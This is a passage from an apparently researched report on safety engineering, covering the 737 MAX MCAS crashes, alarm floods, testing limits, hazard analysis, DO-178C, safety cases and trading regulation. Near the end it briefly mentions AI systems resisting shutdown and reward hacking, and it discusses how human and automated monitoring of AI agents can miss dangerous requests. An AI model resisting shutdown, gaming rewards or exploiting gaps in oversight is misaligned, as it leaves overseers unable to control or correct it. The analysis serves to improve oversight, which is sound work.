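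Automation helped people in some of the studies Bainbridge reviewed. Pilots in a busy cockpit simulator performed better with an autopilot, and in another study they planned more during aircraft emergencies when an autopilot was flying. Automation can therefore help people cope if it frees their attention for the problem. But the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. More than three decades later, Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) reviewed the influence of Bainbridge's paper and described the problems it raised as still unresolved.

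### Mode confusion

Many machines have modes, which are settings that change how the machine responds to the same command. Mode confusion occurs when a person thinks the machine is in one mode but it is in another.

In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Its pilots could set a descent as an angle or as a vertical speed, using the same knob and the same display. They probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in vertical speed mode and descended at 3,300 feet per minute, more than three times as fast as they intended. The display would have shown "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for the speed. Investigators could not prove that confusion between the two modes was the cause, but they considered it one of the most likely explanations. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical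 speed with four digits.

A clearer display helps only if pilots know the mode exists. Boeing did not tell 737 MAX pilots about MCAS, according to AirInsight, an aviation analysis site.

### What MCAS read and moved

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS activated when its reading of the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) exceeded a threshold while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted. It then moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

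The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side. Many plant safety systems compare redundant sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

Boeing first designed MCAS for relatively high speeds and let it move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 Max design, certification* (2019). In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds. Because the stabilizer has to move farther at low speeds to have the same effect, the limit rose to 2.5 degrees.

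That limit applied to each activation, not to the total. MCAS stopped when a pilot used the trim switches on the control wheel, but it pushed the nose down again if the angle-of-attack reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot released them. Boeing assumed that pilots would have fully restored the aircraft's balance by then. If they reversed only 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabilizer would be 2.5 degrees out of position after five activations, as far as if they had ignored one activation. If the angle of attack had really been too high, lowering the nose would have reduced the reading and ended the cycle, but a faulty sensor could keep the cycle going indefinitely.

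Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS either. On earlier 737s, pulling back cut off any automatic nose-down movement of the stabilizer. Boeing disabled that cutoff while MCAS was active because MCAS was supposed to lower the nose even while the pilot was pulling back.

### The three flights

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Bali with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). After several MCAS activations, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. He switched the motor back on, the problem returned, and he switched it off again. The crew flew the rest of the way using the manual trim wheel and landed safely.

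The previous crew reported some of the warnings to an engineer. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* notes, however, that the maintenance log did not record the continuous stall warning or the checklist the crew had used, so the next crew lacked two important clues.

That crew took off from Jakarta the following morning with the same fault. They countered MCAS twice, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from activating. After they retracted the flaps, it activated more than 20 times in six minutes. They reversed most of these movements but did not fully reverse the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

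The FAA then ordered airlines to tell pilots about the symptoms and instruct them to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight if the symptoms occurred. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently turned the switches off after MCAS activated. But the stabilizer was still out of position, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Flight data suggested that the electric motor was on again about 32 seconds before impact. The pilots made two brief corrections, and MCAS activated five seconds later. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

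### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would easily recognize an unwanted stabilizer movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would promptly adjust the trim to relieve heavy forces on the column and follow their memorized procedures. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. The Indonesian investigators put the expected reaction time at three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. A US congressional report quoted by ASIS International, a security association, puts it at four seconds.

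On this basis Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". This classification determined how strict the safety requirements were. After Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, pilots assessed the hazard again in a simulator, and the classification stayed the same.

The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have done but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop. On the real flights, the bad sensor also made the captain's control column vibrate, which warns of an impending stall, and triggered warnings that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. Some of these symptoms called for different checklists, and none of the three crews immediately used the one for a runaway stabilizer.

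The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect pilots' responses. It asked the FAA to require manufacturers of all US airliners to consider every warning that might accompany such a failure, and to develop better methods of testing assumptions about pilots. It also wanted cockpit systems to show which action was most urgent. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had called for better methods of assessing human error.

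Boeing may also have had evidence that its classification was wrong. ASIS International reports a congressional finding that a Boeing test pilot had judged an MCAS activation "catastrophic" and that Boeing concealed this from the FAA. The House Transportation Committee reports that Boeing handled 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

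The NTSB's findings were preliminary, and it did not analyse the pilots' performance. Indonesian investigators also blamed maintenance staff, the pilots and a sensor supplier. One crew did recover from the fault, but an airliner needs a design that lets almost every crew recover. Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* describes Boeing's redesign, in which MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once and lets pilots override it with the column. These changes don't depend on a pilot finding the right checklist in time.

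### Alarm floods

On 24 July 1994 lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff tried to keep part of the plant running, but a valve was stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up over several hours, entered pipework meant mainly for gas and broke a pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

In about the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that the flood of alarms obscured the developing problem. The control screens also lacked an overview that would have shown that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it.

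A single fault can set off many alarms. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* describes a pump that stops unexpectedly and triggers separate alarms for the pump, low flow and low pressure. The faulty sensor on the 737 MAX also set off multiple alarms. Many alarms also require no response. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton et al., cites a 1983 study in which only 7% of alarms led an operator to act.

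People learn to ignore such alarms. Operators at an Australian gas plant routinely ignored them before explosions there killed two people in 1998, according to HPOG's *Alarm handling*. The operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident, at about 12 a minute.

Two guides now set widely used limits. EEMUA 191 comes from an association of industrial equipment users, which published its fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), 30 years after Milford Haven. ISA-18.2 is an American standard. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarizes their targets:

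| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average for each operator console | About 1 alarm per 10 minutes |
| Peak in any 10 minutes | No more than 10 (ISA-18.2) |
| Time spent in a flood | Less than 1% |
| Share of alarms with low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% |

An alarm flood begins when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. At the average alarm rate, an operator has about ten minutes to assess a problem, act and see the process respond.

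At the target rate of one alarm every ten minutes, an operator would receive 72 alarms in a 12-hour shift. At Milford Haven, alarms came at 25 a minute, 250 times the target, and the two operators received almost four shifts' worth in 11 minutes.

Plants need to track the peak alarm rate as well as the average, because 72 alarms in a shift would meet the target even if 60 of them arrived in the same ten minutes. The targets have limited experimental support. According to another article in Chemical Engineering, an operator can manage at most 12 alarms an hour, but such figures need more research on human performance.

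Alarm floods also undermine calculations that count an operator as a safeguard. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, alarms that reduce risk by more than a factor of ten must meet the standards for a safety instrumented system. If a flood raised an operator's failure rate from 10% to 50%, accidents would be five times as frequent, even if the equipment were just as reliable.

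### How traders catch errors

Supervision works better on some trading floors. Meghan Leaver's *Human Factors in Financial Trading* (2017) describes the system she built for staff to report errors and near misses at the medium-sized commodity trading company where she worked. An analysis of about 1,000 incidents found that roughly 1% of trades contained errors. The most common causes were slips, such as pressing the wrong key, and problems with coordination or awareness of what was happening.

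Leaver then studied another 1,042 incidents and found that people's skills averted 96% of errors, mainly through teamwork and awareness of the situation. Traders sit close together, share information and overhear one another, so a colleague may notice a mistake before it causes a loss. Leaver describes traders as the last line of defence and argues that they need a company culture that encourages them to act.

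The 96% figure is probably too high, because staff could not report errors that nobody noticed. It also comes from one firm and from work in which people had time to check each other. A trading program can complete thousands of trades before anyone discusses one. At Knight Capital, staff generally did not read the emails that could have warned them.

### Which design rules survive speed and numbers

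These studies and accidents suggest that designers should give supervisors time to respond, show them which mode a system is in, limit the number of alarms and let them practise manual control. These rules work reasonably well for a chemical process that changes over several minutes, but they are harder to apply to trading programs and large groups of AI agents.

A program that sends an order every 50 microseconds could send 40,000 in the two seconds a person might need to react. Bainbridge argued that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that companies should not build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

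Designers of fast systems can still give supervisors time to respond, but only by having another machine enforce a limit on the system. At their average rate of growth, Knight's unwanted positions would have reached $10 million in about four seconds. If a limit had held their growth to $2 million a minute, staff would have had five minutes before the positions reached that size.

Showing an automated system's mode is useful however fast the system acts. A trader cannot follow each order but can see whether a program is using live or test data, which limits apply and whether the kill switch has worked. When there are thousands of programs, a display has to show mainly the exceptions, and its designers have to decide in advance what counts as one.

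Manual practice differs most between fields. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or use a simulator. People can't trade by hand in microseconds, but trading staff can rehearse stopping a program, working out what positions it holds and selling them safely. Tyler Capital's staff needed these skills when a ship's anchor cut their cables. Supervisors of AI agents might similarly need to do some of the agents' work themselves, or they may lose the ability to recognize a bad result.

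Limiting alarms matters more as the number of machines grows. Suppose 1,000 agents each ask for approval once an hour. A single supervisor would receive a request every 3.6 seconds, and meeting the industrial target of six an hour per supervisor would take 167 people. If a monitoring program passed on only 0.6% of requests, one person could handle them, but no human would review the other 99.4%. Safety would depend mostly on how often the program missed a dangerous request.

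### Studies of people overseeing AI agents

*AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentary on Bainbridge's paper, applies the paper's argument to office workers who monitor AI agents and step in when something goes wrong. Direct evidence on how well people do this is still limited.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people use language-model agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agents planned each task and then carried it out, and people could intervene at both stages. Their involvement could improve the results, but they often trusted plausible plans that were wrong. An approval step may therefore fail when it is most needed.

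People's habits also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each action to watching for problems, which is close to what Bainbridge thought a supervisor of a fast computer could do. The figures don't measure how many errors people missed, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in users giving its agents more freedom.

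Research on simpler AI tools gives another reason for doubt. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse, as Bainbridge's argument would suggest. However, these experiments mostly measured average performance. A supervisor who makes many routine decisions slightly worse could still be worth having if they stop one disastrous payment. Testing this would require experiments in which serious failures are as rare as they are at work.

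## Evidence of safety before use and lessons after accidents

Rare failures are as hard to test for in machines as in the people who supervise them. A company can run a new controller for months without trouble and learn almost nothing about a fault that appears once in a thousand years. Aviation engineers therefore have to justify a system's design as well as test it. Trading firms test their programs and then limit what the programs can do. Recommender companies mostly test changes on live users.

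### The limit of testing

Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is *e*^(−*rt*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *r*, engineers need a failure-free test so long that a worse system would have had less than a 5% chance of passing:

*e*^(−*rt*) = 0.05, so *t* = ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Testing a system against this requirement would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, and would still take 340 years with a thousand copies running side by side. The requirement is nevertheless reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over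 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Fixing errors during the test does not solve the problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used data on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 errors to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last error alone would take about 340,000 years.

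Testing brings diminishing returns because the errors that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one military system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, increasing the total testing time almost twelvefold increased the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new error, so a long failure-free record is weaker evidence that a program is reliable if engineers have changed it recently.

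Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer with no other information should expect after *t*₀ hours without a failure. The chance of surviving another *t* hours is:

*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. Even if all ten of a company's previous systems met their targets, a similar calculation gives the next one only an 11 in 12 chance of doing so, far below the confidence an airliner needs.

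### Programs that fail together

Having several programs vote on each answer would get round this limit if their failures were independent. Engineers could then estimate each program's failure rate in a feasible test and calculate the system's rate from those estimates. Suppose three programs each fail once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two fail together. If the failures are independent, the system's probability of failure is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 in a trillion, per run. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the system's probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

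*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, shows that separately written programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar signals justified launching an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the main run of a million inputs. In the main run, six programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 if failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

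Some of the shared errors came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited precision. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small program and that voting might still be useful.

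AI has made extra versions easy to produce, and two studies from 2026 support both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected. But majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of all possible trios never failed. Ron and colleagues traced most errors to weaknesses in the specification, which Knight and Leveson had thought was not to blame.

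Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from 12 language models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Extra versions are therefore useful, but multiplying their failure rates is not a safe way to estimate how often they will fail together.

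### Looking for hazards in the design

Since testing cannot find every rare fault, engineers also search the design for ways it could cause harm. In failure modes and effects analysis, which dates from the late 1940s, they list each component, how it might fail, and what would follow. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, gives the example of a valve in a water system that dirt or corrosion could jam shut, which would be catastrophic because no water would flow. The valve could also stick open and cause a false alarm.

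This method works well for valves, but it examines one failure at a time and misses accidents in which every part works as designed. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because its software treated a jolt from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, point out that the leg sensors were expected to produce such false signals, but nobody had included this in the software requirements.

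System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, starts from the harm instead of the components. Thomas demonstrates it on a controller for train doors. The analysts first list the hazards: doors closing on someone, doors opening when the train is moving or away from a platform, and people being unable to leave in an emergency. They then draw the control loop and ask when each command would be dangerous if the controller gave it, failed to give it, gave it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long. For the command to open the doors, the main results are:

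| Train | Emergency? | Position | Dangerous to open? | Dangerous not to open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Yes or no | Anywhere | Yes | No |
| Stopped | Yes | Anywhere | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Away from platform | Yes | No |
| Stopped | No | At platform | No | Only if someone is in the doorway |

Each dangerous case becomes a requirement, such as "the controller must not open the doors while the train is moving". The analysts then look for causes. For example, the controller might close the doors on a passenger because it wrongly registers the doorway as clear. A sensor may have failed or reported late, or the designers may never have included one, a cause that an analysis of component failures could not find.

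The table also exposes conflicts. If a moving train catches fire, opening the doors could throw people onto the track, but keeping them shut could trap people with the fire. Thomas assumes that passengers can walk to the next carriage, which is a requirement for the train's designers, not the door controller. Software can check a larger table for cases where acting and not acting are both dangerous.

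STPA still depends on what the analysts think to include. The variables in this teaching example do not include which side of the train the platform is on, so a controller could satisfy every row and still open the doors onto the opposite track. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods did, and many more, at lower cost. They are describing their own method, and a longer list of scenarios does not by itself show that accidents decrease. Their evidence is strongest for software and human error, which the older methods were not designed to handle.

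### Software levels in aviation

Aviation regulators accept DO-178C, a standard published in 2011, as a way to show that an aircraft's software is fit for use. It assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst effect an error could have.

| Level | Worst effect | Objectives to meet | What tests of the code must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the result on its own |
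| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with each outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set coverage |

Level E, for software that cannot affect safety, has no objectives. At the higher levels, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and all code back to a requirement. For many objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

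The rule for Level A keeps testing manageable. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 possible combinations, but as few as 11 tests can show that each condition affects the decision. If software allows reverse thrust only when the wheels on both sides bear the aircraft's weight, three tests are enough: both sides loaded, only the left, and only the right.

Code can pass these tests and still contribute to an accident. When a Tupolev airliner made a soft landing in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so reverse thrust was unavailable. The pilots expected it to work and applied high engine power, which, according to Leveson and Thomas, pushed the aircraft forward until it hit an embankment. The software had met its requirement, which did not account for such a landing.

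The levels also depend on a correct assessment of the hazard. Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS ordinarily leads to Level C, and a catastrophic rating to Level A. Even at Level A, nobody has to show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that the billion-hour requirement for airliners excludes software faults, and DO-178C assigns no failure rate to its levels. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, a senior official at the British regulator that had certified the Airbus A320, admitting that the regulator could not fully verify the aircraft's software. Regulators approve such aircraft on the judgement that a careful process produces good software. Airliners' safety record supports that judgement, but the record accumulates only after the aircraft enter service.

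### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965. It spread to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Developers who write a safety case choose their own methods and explain why these are enough, whereas a standard such as DO-178C prescribes what they do.

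Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. For the train doors, the top claim might be that passengers will not fall from a moving train. Each claim below it would address a cause found in the hazard analysis. One might be that the controller cannot open the doors above walking pace, and the evidence for it might include tests of an interlock and failure data for its speed sensor. Engineers also have to state their assumptions in the tree, for example that staff inspect the interlock every month, so that readers can challenge them.

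Feakins and colleagues say that a safety case should begin with the design and continue until the system leaves service. A company that writes one just before launch may only justify a decision it has already made, which critics call "paper safety". Britain's air force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, but one of the planes caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. A government review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved.

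### ACAS X, decision-making inside aviation

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote and adjusted its rules by hand over many years, until nobody could explain the reasons for some of them. Its successor, ACAS X, calculates its advice from a model of the problem. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) identifies noisy sensors and differences in how pilots respond as major difficulties.

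The designers treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and the chosen action. The state *s* includes the aircraft's relative height, their climb rates and the time until they meet. Each action *a* is a piece of advice or silence, and *C* is its immediate cost. The lowest expected total cost from each state is:

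*J*(*s*) = min over *a* of [*C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) · *J*(*s*′)]

Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 1 to a near-collision and 0.01 to an alert, because needless alerts disturb pilots. If an alert would cut the risk of a near-collision from 0.5% to 0.1%, the expected penalty is 0.005 for staying silent and 0.011 for alerting, so the system stays silent. If an alert would cut the risk from 5% to 1%, the expected penalties are 0.05 and 0.02, so the system alerts the pilots. The risk of staying silent reflects that the system can still alert them a second later.

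Computers work backwards from the moment of closest approach and store the costs in a table that the aircraft uses during flight. A table covering every position and speed would be too large, so *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos) splits the problem into two smaller ones. The advice affects only vertical movement, while horizontal movement determines how much time remains. The result fits in ordinary computer memory.

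The table's advice depends on the accuracy of the model used to compute it. An early version of the model assumed that pilots respond to every alert in a fixed way. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, warned that flights could be less safe when pilots respond differently, and it extended the method to pilots who respond unpredictably. Boeing's assessment of MCAS made a similar assumption about pilots, but the designers of the collision avoidance system could change theirs and recalculate the advice.

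ACAS X has flown billions of hours in simulation, according to MGHPCC's *ACAS X*. By the 3/*r* rule, 3 billion hours would support a claim of one failure per billion hours, but only for simulated aircraft. If real pilots or drones behave in ways the simulation leaves out, more simulated hours will not reveal it.

Researchers have also tried to prove properties of ACAS X. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* examines methods for checking the system's probabilistic model and reports shortcomings in the existing tools. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved under what conditions a given piece of advice keeps two aircraft apart, assuming that the aircraft move as the equations predict. They then checked a version of the real table against these results and found some cases where its advice conflicted with the proof. The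 verification was partial, but it found errors that simulation might have missed. ACAS X also has narrow authority on airliners, because it normally advises the pilots, who fly the manoeuvre themselves.

### Components that learn

ACAS X's designers calculated its table from a model they had written, and anyone can look up an entry, although MGHPCC describes the system as machine learning. Researchers later trained neural networks to imitate the much larger table for drones, which reduced the storage needed from about 2 gigabytes to 3 megabytes. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several safety properties of these prototype networks and found one network that violated a property. The proofs could take hours or days, even though each network had only 300 internal units.

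DO-178C is poorly suited to neural networks. A network's individual learned weights don't correspond to requirements. Its code is mostly multiplication and addition with few decisions, so a handful of tests can run every statement without showing how the network will behave on an unfamiliar input.

General industrial standards have been cautious about AI. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the standard behind safety integrity levels (SILs), recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives more detailed guidance. It sorts AI by its role, from making safety decisions to having no influence on them, and by how well existing safety methods apply. Engineers can treat a small model they fully understand much like ordinary software. They need additional evidence for a model that existing methods cannot fully cover, and for some models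 no known set of methods is enough. The report sets no requirements, so a company cannot certify a product against it.

In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on machine learning that assists people or works with them. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent them, and test how well the model handles new data from those conditions. The guidance does not cover models that keep learning in service. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed standards and invited comments until February 2026. The approach extends the logic of DO-178C by checking the data and the training as well as the code. It cannot remove the limit on testing, so a learned component with wide authority would still need something like the simple backup controller in the Simplex design.

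### What trading firms must test

A trading firm that wanted 95% confidence that its program would run out of control less than once in 20 years would need 60 years of trouble-free trading, but most programs change many times a year. European rules in force since 2018 therefore combine testing with limits on use. Before a firm deploys or substantially changes an algorithm, it must test, in an environment separate from live trading, that the algorithm behaves as intended, does not contribute to disorderly trading and still works in stressed markets. When the firm first releases the algorithm, it must limit the markets it trades in and the size and number of its orders.

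Each year the firm must also assess its systems and controls. Its risk managers write a report, internal auditors check it and senior managers approve it. As part of the assessment, the firm tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and trades they received in the previous six months.

Knight Capital would have had to test whether its new code worked, but the fault was in old code on a server that a technician had missed. A limited first release might have contained the losses. The stress test also measures volume more than behaviour, because a simulated market cannot easily reproduce how other firms' programs would react.

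Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU. In August 2025, its Financial Conduct Authority published a review of controls at firms that trade with their own money. The regulator found improvements since its earlier work, but some self-assessments lacked detail, and some compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the people who built the algorithms. This lack of knowledge matters because trading algorithms, unlike flight software, are not normally approved by an outside body before use.

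### What platforms must assess

When recommender companies experiment on live users, the test exposes people to the possible harm. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to public health, children, elections, fundamental rights and several other interests, including how their recommenders contribute. They must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. Independent auditors check their compliance each year, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

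The Commission used the rule against TikTok in April 2024. The company had not submitted a risk assessment before launching an app in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

These assessments are much looser than a safety case. The law doesn't set an acceptable level of harm or prescribe a method, and each company judges its own product using data that outsiders mostly cannot see. Aviation's precision would be hard to copy because engineers agree on what counts as a crash but not on how much a feed may polarize its readers. A company could still state in advance which results would make it cancel a launch, as it already does with the guardrail metrics in its experiments.

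### How accidents become shared knowledge

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. The accident led to a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA staff remove names before sharing a report, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

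Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman argue in *Preventing Crashes* that trading needs a similar system, along with independent investigations modelled on those of the NTSB, which can recommend changes but cannot punish anyone. The NTSB can therefore examine a regulator's mistakes, as it did when it criticized the FAA's guidance after the 737 MAX crashes. Most of what the public knows about Knight's trading failure comes from an SEC order that also imposed a fine. Clearfield and colleagues expect firms facing such orders to give investigators as little help as possible and to fix only the faults the order names.

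They also warn against the kind of duty to keep quoting prices that Min and Borch favoured, because it may deter a firm from stopping a faulty program. Reports of near misses could show how often this happens.

Aviation's system for sharing safety information would be difficult to copy. An airline loses customers when a competitor's aircraft crashes, so it benefits from sharing what it knows. A trading firm, however, may profit from a rival's error and could reveal its strategy by reporting its own. Aviation's system also has limits. In November 2018, soon after the Lion Air crash, a US captain complained in a confidential report that the 737 MAX's flight manual was inadequate, but a second 737 MAX crashed four months later.

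Platforms have no comparable system. Much of the public evidence on Facebook's 2018 formula comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, copied and released in 2021. More has emerged through lawsuits. According to court filings unsealed in November 2025, Meta ended a study after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and lonely. Meta said the study's method was flawed. Leakers and lawyers choose documents that support their case, and a company that expects its documents to become public has a reason to do less research or write less down.

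Since October 2025, researchers approved under the Digital Services Act have been able to request internal data from large platforms to study these risks, but they have no power to question staff about a particular decision. The Commission can interview people who consent and inspect a company's premises, but it also imposes fines, so companies have the same reason to be guarded with it as trading firms have with the SEC.

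## Whether AI safety ideas reached practitioners

Lessons from accidents spread slowly even within one industry. Ideas that cross between fields are harder to trace, because engineers with similar problems often find similar answers. A trading firm may have added a kill switch because it copied factories, because its staff read about AI systems that resist shutdown, or because it lost money on a program it could not stop. A cited source, a person who worked in both fields or a distinctive term would be better evidence of borrowing than a similar design. "Kill switch" is not distinctive, since machines had stop buttons long before anyone studied AI safety. "Reward hacking" and "constitutional" training are stronger evidence because both terms come from AI research.

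By this test, financial regulators and some recommender researchers have borrowed from AI safety. The evidence for trading firms and plant engineers is much weaker.

### Nuclear and systems engineers study the markets

After the Flash Crash, the UK government ran a project on the future of computer trading. Two of the reviews it commissioned drew explicitly on older safety engineering. Bloomfield and Wetherilt (2012), in *Computer trading and systemic risk*, compared the systems that shut down nuclear reactors with the risk controls in financial markets.

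Market trading halts and nuclear shutdown systems both stop operations when a measurement crosses a threshold. Nuclear engineers also specify how reliable the shutdown system must be, including how often it may fail when needed and how often it may stop the plant needlessly, perhaps once in ten years. Markets had no formal equivalent. They also had no numerical target for tolerable crash risk, so nobody could weigh the cost of another safeguard against the risk it removed, as the nuclear industry does.

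Bloomfield and Wetherilt saw why the method would be hard to transfer from nuclear plants to markets. A reactor's protection system depends on instruments that show the plant's state, but experts disagree about whether a market about to crash looks any different from one on an ordinary day. Trading programs also change much faster than nuclear plants, which change their procedures over months and their equipment over years. Traders might find ways to profit from a new safeguard.

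They imagined layers of protection. An exchange should survive one rogue algorithm, an "as yet un-designed protection" would handle many algorithms behaving dangerously together, and further measures would stop failures from spreading between markets. The project did not allow policy recommendations, so they ended with questions, such as whether markets could have numerical risk targets. Europe's 2018 trading rules set no maximum failure rate for a firm's kill switch.

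In the other review, *The global financial markets*, the computer scientists Cliff and Northrop called the Flash Crash a "normal failure", adapting Perrow's term for accidents that follow from a system's design. They compared markets to London's Millennium Bridge, which was stable when empty but swayed when crowds walked across it. Testing the bridge without people, or a trading program without other traders, would not reveal the problem.

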